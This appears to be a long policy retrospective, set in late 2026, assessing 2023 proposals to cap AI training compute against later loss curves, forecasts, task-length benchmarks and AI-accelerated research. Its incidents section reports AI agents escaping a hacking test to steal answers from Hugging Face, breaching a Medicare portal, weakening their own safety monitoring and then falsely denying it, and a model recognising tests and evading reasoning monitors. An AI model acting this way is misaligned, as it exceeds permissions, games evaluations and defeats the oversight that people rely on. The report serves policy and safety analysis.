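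Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published in December, falls more evenly. 机器之心 lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2 later reached 0.237. Three internal models from August, September and November have losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. The loss fell at a rate of about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and about 0.04 a year from there to the November model. The rate only about doubled, and the comparison slightly exaggerates the increase because internal models appear on the chart before any release.

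Better methods probably explain more of the progress here, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. That limit is less than three times Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a loss of 0.279. Under the 2020 scaling law, tripling the compute would lower the loss only to about 0.264. If any of the models with a loss of 0.250 or below took less than 10^26 FLOP, better methods must account for most of the improvement.

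### Why the two companies' losses aren't comparable

Kaplan notes that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). These numbers therefore don't show that Claude predicts text better than GPT.

The units differ because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other splits it into 900 longer tokens, its loss per token is 1.00, so it wrongly looks worse. The same problem can occur within one company. OpenAI changed how it splits text when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve may not correct for this. If it doesn't, models could have made real progress during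 some of the stretch after GPT-4 where the curve is flat.

Loss also depends on the test text. Any model will have a lower loss on code than on a novel, because code is more predictable. A model that trained on more code will also do better on OpenAI's test without necessarily being better at anything else. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the curve because, given what they trained on, their ability to predict code is a poor measure of their general ability.

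Companies can solve both problems if they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's test set and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model underneath GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is fair because both models split text into tokens the same way. For companies whose models split text differently, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token. The companies would still need to agree on a test set that none of them had trained on.

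### More ability at the same loss

Kaplan's figures show that better post-training made Anthropic's models more capable while pretraining loss stayed the same, as also happened at OpenAI. AECI in the table is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own measure) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
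| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models have the same loss, but the last scores 10.5 points higher than the first. Most of that gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length before answering. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in less than a year, from GPT-4o to o3. Epoch AI found that the best models without this kind of reasoning improved by about 6 points a year, so the same gain would have taken them more than three and a half years.

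The RL behind these gains takes compute too. Reasoning models also use more compute for every answer, so some of the apparent gain in training efficiency comes from shifting compute from training to use.

Loss can also fall faster without a matching jump in capability. When OpenAI's loss began to fall 4 to 10 times as fast in 2026, METR found no similar jump in its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 机器之心 reports. This is odd because Pachocki expects each further drop in loss to bring a larger gain in intelligence as models approach the limit of what is predictable. The new models may have become especially good at predicting OpenAI's code. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the loss curve could be a quirk of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. OpenAI also may not yet have done enough RL on its better pretrained models to bring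 out their full capability.

METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's researchers thought help from AI was a large part of the reason.

A late-2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page on LessWrong, gives a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Nobody credited the first speedup to AI doing the research, because AI agents weren't good enough then. The second could have come from the same switch to large-scale RL, made a year later at Anthropic. On this view, each company has sped up once, and there is no reason yet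 to expect another doubling.

If METR is right, the pace could keep rising as the models improve, and an estimate of sixfold a year would soon be too low. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could come as early as 2027. OpenAI says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

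## What was expected in 2023 and what happened

Everyone who proposed a compute limit in 2023 had some expectation of how large training runs would become and what the resulting models could do. Two sets of forecasts from around that time are detailed enough to check. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts answered questions between June and October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in autumn 2023, some months after GPT-4's release. In both, respondents mostly expected slower progress than occurred.

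### The size and cost of training runs

The superforecasters badly underestimated how much companies would spend. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the high end of their range was only $70 million. Many took what they thought a run cost at the time and multiplied it by a modest factor. Some teams argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for years.

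The $35 million figure was already too low in 2023, judging by Epoch AI's estimates. Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $53 million in July 2024 at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, and xAI spent roughly $500 million on Grok 4 a year later.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had made a much higher forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025, though by 2022 she thought this less likely. If Grok 4 was the most expensive run of 2025, her figure was about twice the actual cost. It may have been closer than that, because she expected the most expensive run to be an unreleased one.

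The efficiency forecasts matter more for a fixed cap. Cotra expected the compute needed for a given ability to halve every 2 to 3.5 years, or a 1.2- to 1.4-fold improvement a year, although she had spent very little time on this number. The superforecasters expected about 1.5-fold a year, for image recognition only. Measured gains for language models have been roughly threefold to sixfold a year. The comparison is loose because the three figures refer to different tasks, but anyone who relied on the forecasts would have expected a cap of 10^24 FLOP to correspond to the same level of ability for much longer than it did.

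Some of the errors were avoidable. Hadshar reports that a few forecasters used price data so old that they predicted computation would cost more in the future than it did when they made their forecasts.

By March 2024, expectations of compute had risen a lot. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), published slightly too late to count as a 2023 forecast, projected that frontier models would use about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Grok 4's training run, still the largest with a published estimate, used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4's. Even if no run has been larger, growth of 2.5-fold a year from now would reach Scharre's level by the end of 2030, so his projection could still prove right.

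### How quickly models would improve

The tournament's organisers have now scored 38 of its 172 questions. Four of these concerned AI test results, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
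|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on every question, but they too thought each result less likely than not.

Grace and colleagues asked respondents when each of 39 tasks would become feasible for AI. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get an AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. In the combined forecast, writing a good machine-learning paper had a 50% chance of becoming feasible within 19 years, routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, and solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem within 27 years, or by around 2050.

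In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI used a method from unpublished human work, which the company denies. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had more human help than the survey question allowed, but a date anywhere near 2050 would still be hard to defend.

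The forecasts for practical computer work were better. Respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 an AI could build a website with payment processing from scratch, or download and fine-tune a language model by itself. Understanding AI gives METR's estimates of the longest programming tasks that models could complete, measured by how long a human programmer would need. GPT-4 could do tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The length doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. A model that can complete 12-hour tasks can probably build the payment website, two years before the survey's date.

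On the survey's broadest question, the researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. In a similar survey in 2022, the 50% date was 2060. It had therefore moved 13 years closer in one year, after moving by only a year between 2016 and 2022.

The 2047 date is imprecise, though, because the answers varied with how the question was asked. Half of the respondents named the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and their answers put the machines 17 years away. The other half gave the chance for particular years, which put the machines 34 years away. For questions about occupations instead of tasks, the 50% date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job.

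### Who would be able to build strong models

One objection to compute limits was that they would let others catch up with the leading labs. Lukas Gloor argued in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance* (May 2023) that people were overstating this. He expected the high cost of compute to remain a big barrier, even as chips got cheaper, and thought export controls had already strengthened America's lead.

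Scharre estimated that developers cut off from the newest chips could match a frontier model two to three years after it appeared, if better methods stayed widely available. He also expected those developers to pay about ten times as much for training by 2027 if export controls worked perfectly.

Chinese developers have stayed much closer than that, even with cheap training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind American developers, and that the gap would still be well below Scharre's range if they couldn't learn from the leaders.

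The slow growth of the largest training runs probably helped Chinese companies stay close to the frontier. If the compute used to train the best American models had kept growing four or five times each year, a model like DeepSeek-V3 would have been much further behind. But most of the best models of 2025 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, and Chinese companies could make up much of that difference with good engineering.

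Gloor was closer to the truth about who leads. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes developing a cutting-edge model as a multi-billion-dollar project that only five companies have been able to afford. Scharre had also warned that rising costs might leave the frontier to a handful of companies. High costs kept almost everyone from taking the lead, but others still followed a few months behind. The worry that others would catch up under a compute cap is therefore more serious than Gloor thought, since a country that stopped at the cap might lose its lead within a year if others kept going.

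### When severe misuse would become possible

The best-known forecast of misuse came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. That period ended in July 2026.

Amodei predicted that models would make attacks possible, not that anyone would carry them out, so counting attacks isn't enough to test his prediction. The fairest test is whether a model could give serious help to an attacker without expert training. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule this out. That gives Amodei's prediction some support, but the judgement came from his own company, and being unable to rule out a capability is much weaker evidence than demonstrating it.

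Other forecasts of severe harm are even harder to score. In the 2023 survey, 73% of respondents thought that dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, but they didn't say when they expected it to happen. Hadshar also gives the tournament's forecasts for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, which were 0.01% from the superforecasters and 0.35% from the AI experts. Although the experts' figure is 35 times higher, a catastrophe-free 2030 would hardly favour either group, because the superforecasters gave that outcome 99.99% and the experts gave it 99.65%.

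The same is true of a forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Users gave about a 4% chance that an AI failure would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

### The changes that few people expected

Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been if the previous decade had seen half as much of each of five things: researcher effort, decline in computing costs, work on training data, funding and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and that less researcher effort and less algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. They may well have been right about the decade before 2023, but their answers were a poor guide to the next three years.

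In 2023, Scharre expected compute to become more important over the following 10 to 15 years. He thought progress might come to depend heavily on better algorithms in the 2030s, once rising costs slowed the growth of training runs. By 2025, the best models no longer needed the largest training runs, even though money and chips were still plentiful.

The main reason was reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several trend lines to each of four measures of AI ability and tests how well each line predicts data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. It also notes that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster in October 2024, about when these models arrived.

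Some people foresaw parts of this. Gloor wrote in May 2023 that some researchers saw a significant chance of reaching transformative AI with a few changes to GPT-4's design, perhaps some improvements in how people run the finished model, and a few more orders of magnitude of compute. Much of what happened next fits the description of improvements in how people run models. Gloor cited these improvements as a reason to restrict compute soon, but a limit on training compute doesn't cover them.

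AI agents weren't a complete surprise either. Seven of the survey's tasks required an AI to work without further human input. Respondents expected three, including finding and fixing a security flaw in a popular open-source project, to become feasible within ten years, and the other four to take longer. The survey had no question about how central agents would become. By mid-2026, Second Thoughts suggested that coding agents might be the most important technology of the moment, because they earned so much money and sped up AI research.

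The survey asked about that second effect, AI improving AI, only as something that might follow machines that outperform people at everything. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of such machines. But AI began to speed up AI research while there were still many jobs it couldn't do. This is a problem for any plan that waits for human-level AI before acting, because progress may speed up before then.

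### METR's review of research at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR also interviewed about 15 staff and saw test scores for models Anthropic had not released.

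METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's report as saying that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based partly on AECI, Anthropic's ability index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

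Scores rose faster, but METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which fits Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the speedup by October 2026, but that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Human researchers still directed the work and mostly used the models as assistants.

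Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, those using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. But a 12-fold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling overall. If staff were 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, the whole would take about half as long.

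Measuring code output has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Its full report was about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could say publicly that it had seen no strong sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it couldn't publish the analysis behind that conclusion. Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post on X, which the Indian news site ETV Bharat reproduced. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could also show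 other companies how to go faster.

There is no sign that Anthropic dictated the conclusions, and METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's team also disagreed about some findings. I would give a fair amount of weight to the doubling and rather less to the claim about bottlenecks, because METR says its view of bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data.

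The result surprised specialists. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### The case that AI does less in real work

Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that forecasters have paid too much attention to benchmarks. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models succeed at real tasks inside the company. By Naam's calculation, OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's do so at tasks of about nine minutes. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Predictions from benchmark scores are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, is more than 100 times too high.

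Part of this gap arises because METR measures a task by how long a generally skilled programmer would need, while a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would still leave benchmark predictions three or four times too high.

Naam also found that the length of task OpenAI's models could handle grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark trends predicted. This is harder to explain by the difference between specialists and other programmers, because a constant difference wouldn't affect the growth rate. Staff may have given the models harder and messier work as the models improved, so that the success rate understated their progress, but the published figures don't show whether this happened.

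Naam and METR could both be right. An assistant that reliably finishes 16-minute tasks can save a researcher a lot of time without being able to run a project, and METR found that most of the speedup came from assistance. The two disagree more about what comes next. For AI to take over research within a year or so, models would need to become reliable at long tasks soon, and Naam's data gives a good reason to doubt that they will.

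How much of Anthropic's progress came from AI is also in dispute. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the progress. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in every other kind of spending. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had raised the same possibility earlier in 2026.

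In the earlier article *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated from benchmark scores that Claude Mythos Preview would manage tasks of about six hours at 80% reliability. Naam gives the measured figure as four hours. The benchmark method was therefore too optimistic here even in predicting the result of another benchmark, though by much less than it was for real work.

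### How much the scoring can prove

Todd later scored forecasts more systematically in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), comparing predictions from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it reached $100 billion in July.

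These forecasts date from about April 2025 onwards, so they can't show who was right in 2023. Superforecasters were also less accurate than experts on the tournament's AI questions, which is some evidence of a lasting pattern. But company leaders weren't a separate group in the tournament, and their good record since 2025 doesn't mean their statements in 2023 were equally accurate.

The people who made memorable public forecasts about AI in 2023 were not a random sample of those who had thought about it. They tended to have strong views, and some had companies or campaigns to promote. If hundreds of people make bold predictions, a few will be right by luck, and others will quote those few afterwards. A forecast from someone like Amodei deserves attention because he knows the technology, but one success would be weak evidence that he is reliable.

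The tournament and the survey are better evidence because the organisers chose the questions in advance and reported everyone's answers together, but they still have selection problems. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part in the survey. In a check of who replied, people working in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. The survey may therefore have missed some of the people who knew most about what the leading companies were building.

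The tournament's four AI results are also not independent, because a forecaster who underestimated language models in general would have done badly on all of them. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so their tendency to expect too little change was specific to AI.

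Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term AI risk, so we can't use their record to judge whether a cap was a good idea.

Individual forecasters in the tournament couldn't beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. But that rule would not have worked for the size of training runs, because the largest published estimate is now far below the earlier trend.

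## What models above the proposed levels have done in use

When Miotti and Wasil proposed a cap of 10^24 FLOP at the end of October 2023, people had already been using GPT-4 for seven months, at about 21 times that level. Models above the cap have now been in mass use for more than three and a half years without causing a catastrophe. Until the end of 2025, there was little sign of the dangers the proposals were about. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers, and the best models became extremely good at hacking.

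### The quiet years, 2023 to 2025

Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT and its competitors in this period, and by mid-2025 developers had released more than 30 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Some people used them for fraud or fake images. As far as anyone has reported, nobody used a model to kill large numbers of people, and no model escaped its developer's control and did serious damage.

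Llama 3.1 405B is probably the best test. Since July 2024, anyone with enough chips has been able to download it, train away its safeguards and run it with nobody watching, and Meta can't take it back. The same is now true of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which are above 10^24 FLOP but below 10^25. If models like these were enough for a malicious person to cause a disaster, someone has had plenty of time to do it.

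The simplest explanation is that the models of those years couldn't do much by themselves.

### How long a task models can complete

METR measures the length of each task by paying software, machine-learning and security specialists to attempt it and recording how long they take. It then runs a model on the same task six times. Using the results from more than a hundred tasks, METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for people. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon is a measure of difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

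The figures for the first seven models below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Marcus, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

| Model | Release | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
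| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

The recent figures are very rough. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR needs tasks that the model usually fails in order to estimate where the model's success rate falls to 50%, and its longest tasks took people only about 30 hours. The estimate was originally 14.5 hours, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed it to 8 or 20. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent results by up to a quarter, which probably explains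 why the estimate is now 12 hours. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

The growth in task length is much more certain than the length itself. Even if Claude Opus 4.6 could do only 5-hour tasks, the length had grown 75-fold since GPT-4, doubling every 5.6 months. If it could do 66-hour tasks, the length had grown 990-fold, doubling every 3.5 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, although a consistent error in those times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3.

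In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she thought this much too conservative. METR then added longer tasks to its set and published new results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this update found the working-week horizon shown in the table and a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the new tasks are comparable with the old ones, the result is close to the top of Cotra's January range.

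Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, objects that 50% reliability is a low standard and that the tasks are nearly all software. Requiring 80% cuts the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview from 16 hours to 4. METR also found that models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

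Ordinary work is harder for models too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That puts the 50% point at no more than a few hours, at least ten times shorter than the benchmark suggests. When Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

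Unfortunately, this weakness limits hacking less than most other skills. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and a computer can check whether a break-in worked. A model can therefore be excellent at hacking even if it does an employee's work badly.

### The incidents of 2026

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" (October 2026). In June, one agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026).

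In the best-known incident, in July, a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the answers. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) links to an OpenAI report on another breach during ExploitGym tests, on 19 July, that targeted OpenAI's own infrastructure. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (October 2026).

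The training compute of these models is unknown, but it is almost certainly above 10^24.

Mowshowitz writes in *AI #178* that OpenAI presented the Hugging Face break-in largely as an infrastructure problem that better containment and supervision would fix. Mowshowitz thinks the real problem is that training has produced models that will do almost anything to complete a task, including things they know the user wouldn't want. On this view, better containment would help only for a while, because these agents weren't trying hard to hide what they did and later ones may.

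OpenAI has since built a test, based on the incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, attacked targets outside its permission 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement if the model behaves the same way outside the test. But Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6 Astra was often aware that it was being tested. It may have recognised this test, which would make its score of zero much weaker evidence of how it behaves in use. GPT-6 Astra's successor shows more signs of this awareness, and in some tests it is also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

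GPT-5.6 deleted some users' files after confusing a temporary folder with the user's main folder. OpenAI called this an honest mistake that happened most often when users had turned off the protections.

Criminals have also benefited from better models. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks" (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to other models. The Centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods. It also said good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

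Open-weight models complicate the choice of a threshold. In its findings, the Centre doesn't identify the ones that attackers used, but most open-weight models whose total training compute is known fall below an oversight threshold of 10^25.

The most capable models are now far better at hacking than attacks so far suggest. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because it was so good at finding flaws in software. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its highest risk rating, "Critical", for cybersecurity and its second-highest, "High", for biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that eight large technology companies joined the US government in December in urging everyone to switch quickly to new forms of encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had found cryptographic weaknesses, which they say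 pose no immediate threat to the public.

### What a cap would have cost

The clearest examples of what people would have gone without under the proposed limits are in mathematics. In July 2026, Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was about functions that move points in space using only addition and multiplication. It held that such a function can always be reversed if it stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere. Fable found a function that meets this condition but sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so there is no way to tell from the result which of them a point started at. A reader can check this by hand in a few minutes.

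In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about how prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem two months earlier.

A cap held at 10^24 FLOP would probably have delayed all of this by years. By the estimate given earlier, the best model under the cap would now score about 2.0 on Ho and colleagues' ability scale, against 2.65 for GPT-5. If better methods add 0.3 a year, developers under the cap would match GPT-5 in early 2029. On the slower fit, which starts them at 1.6 and adds 0.2 a year, they would match it in about 2032. The models that produced these proofs are much stronger than GPT-5, so the proofs would have come later still. If governments had lowered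 the cap as methods improved, as several of its supporters wanted, general-purpose models might never have become capable of such proofs.

The loss might have been smaller than this, because Miotti and Wasil's international facility could have trained larger models once it had good evidence that they were safe, and then used them for science. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold 2 would also have been legal.

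The harm done by a delay also depends on what is delayed. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and few people would have suffered if the proof had come in 2032, but a similar delay to a new medicine could lead to many deaths. In judging the harm of a cap, how much general-purpose models speed up medical research therefore matters more than famous theorems, though it is much harder to measure.

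Some of the benefits are closely tied to the harms. Since April, companies have used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in critical software. This work is valuable partly because attackers will soon have similar models. If everyone obeyed a cap, neither the companies nor the attackers would have such models.

### Was the cap a mistake or a precaution?

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania, a writer on politics and economics, sides with those who think AI is a "normal technology". He prefers market indicators to the opinions of people in the industry, and uses Naam's figures on real work to question the steep curves that alarm others. Marcus also thinks the panic over METR's chart is misplaced. Their view of AI supports a strong case against a compute cap, though neither article is about the caps proposed in 2023.

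The case against a cap is that developers passed 10^24 and then 10^25, and released some of the models for anyone to modify, without the feared disaster. On this view, the direct damage from the 2026 incidents was limited, and ordinary security would have stopped most of the criminal attacks. A cap would have prevented large benefits to avoid harms that people could manage in other ways. It would also have left safety researchers studying weak models that hadn't yet shown the behaviour they needed to fix. OpenAI's figures give this last point some support. The time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, and grew noticeably faster after the Hugging Face incident.

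Supporters of a cap can reply that they never expected the models of 2023 to cause a catastrophe. Miotti and Wasil wrote that frontier systems were "not yet powerful enough to pose extinction risks", and gave this as a reason to act quickly, while only a few companies could build them. The cap was meant to stop later models, so the case for it does not depend on GPT-4 having been dangerous.

Mowshowitz is alarmed about what those later models will do. In July, Mowshowitz argued that if developers can't fix the tendency behind the Hugging Face break-in, they should restart training with a new approach and go no further until it works. At Thanksgiving, Mowshowitz was thankful "that we are not dead yet" and added that we don't yet seem doomed, which is consistent with believing that the danger is growing.

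This reply is convincing about the years up to 2025 but less so about 2026. If a cap at 10^24 was a precaution against models several generations later, some of those models now exist. Each new generation that people use without disaster makes it look more likely that the cap was stricter than necessary, even if a higher cap turns out to be right. But the incidents also show that the worry about later models was partly justified, since OpenAI's agents attacked another company to pass a test.

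### How little a quiet period proves

Suppose someone in 2023 can't decide between two views. One gives a 1% chance of an AI disaster by the end of 2026, and the other gives 10%. They start with even odds between the two. No disaster happens, which the first view gave a 99% chance and the second 90%. The probability they should now give the 10% view is

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.48

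So the probability that the more pessimistic view is right falls only from 50% to about 48%. If each view gives the same chance of disaster for the next period of equal length as it did for the last, the overall estimate of disaster falls from 5.5% to 5.3%. It would take about 23 such quiet periods in a row to reduce the probability of the more pessimistic view to 10%.

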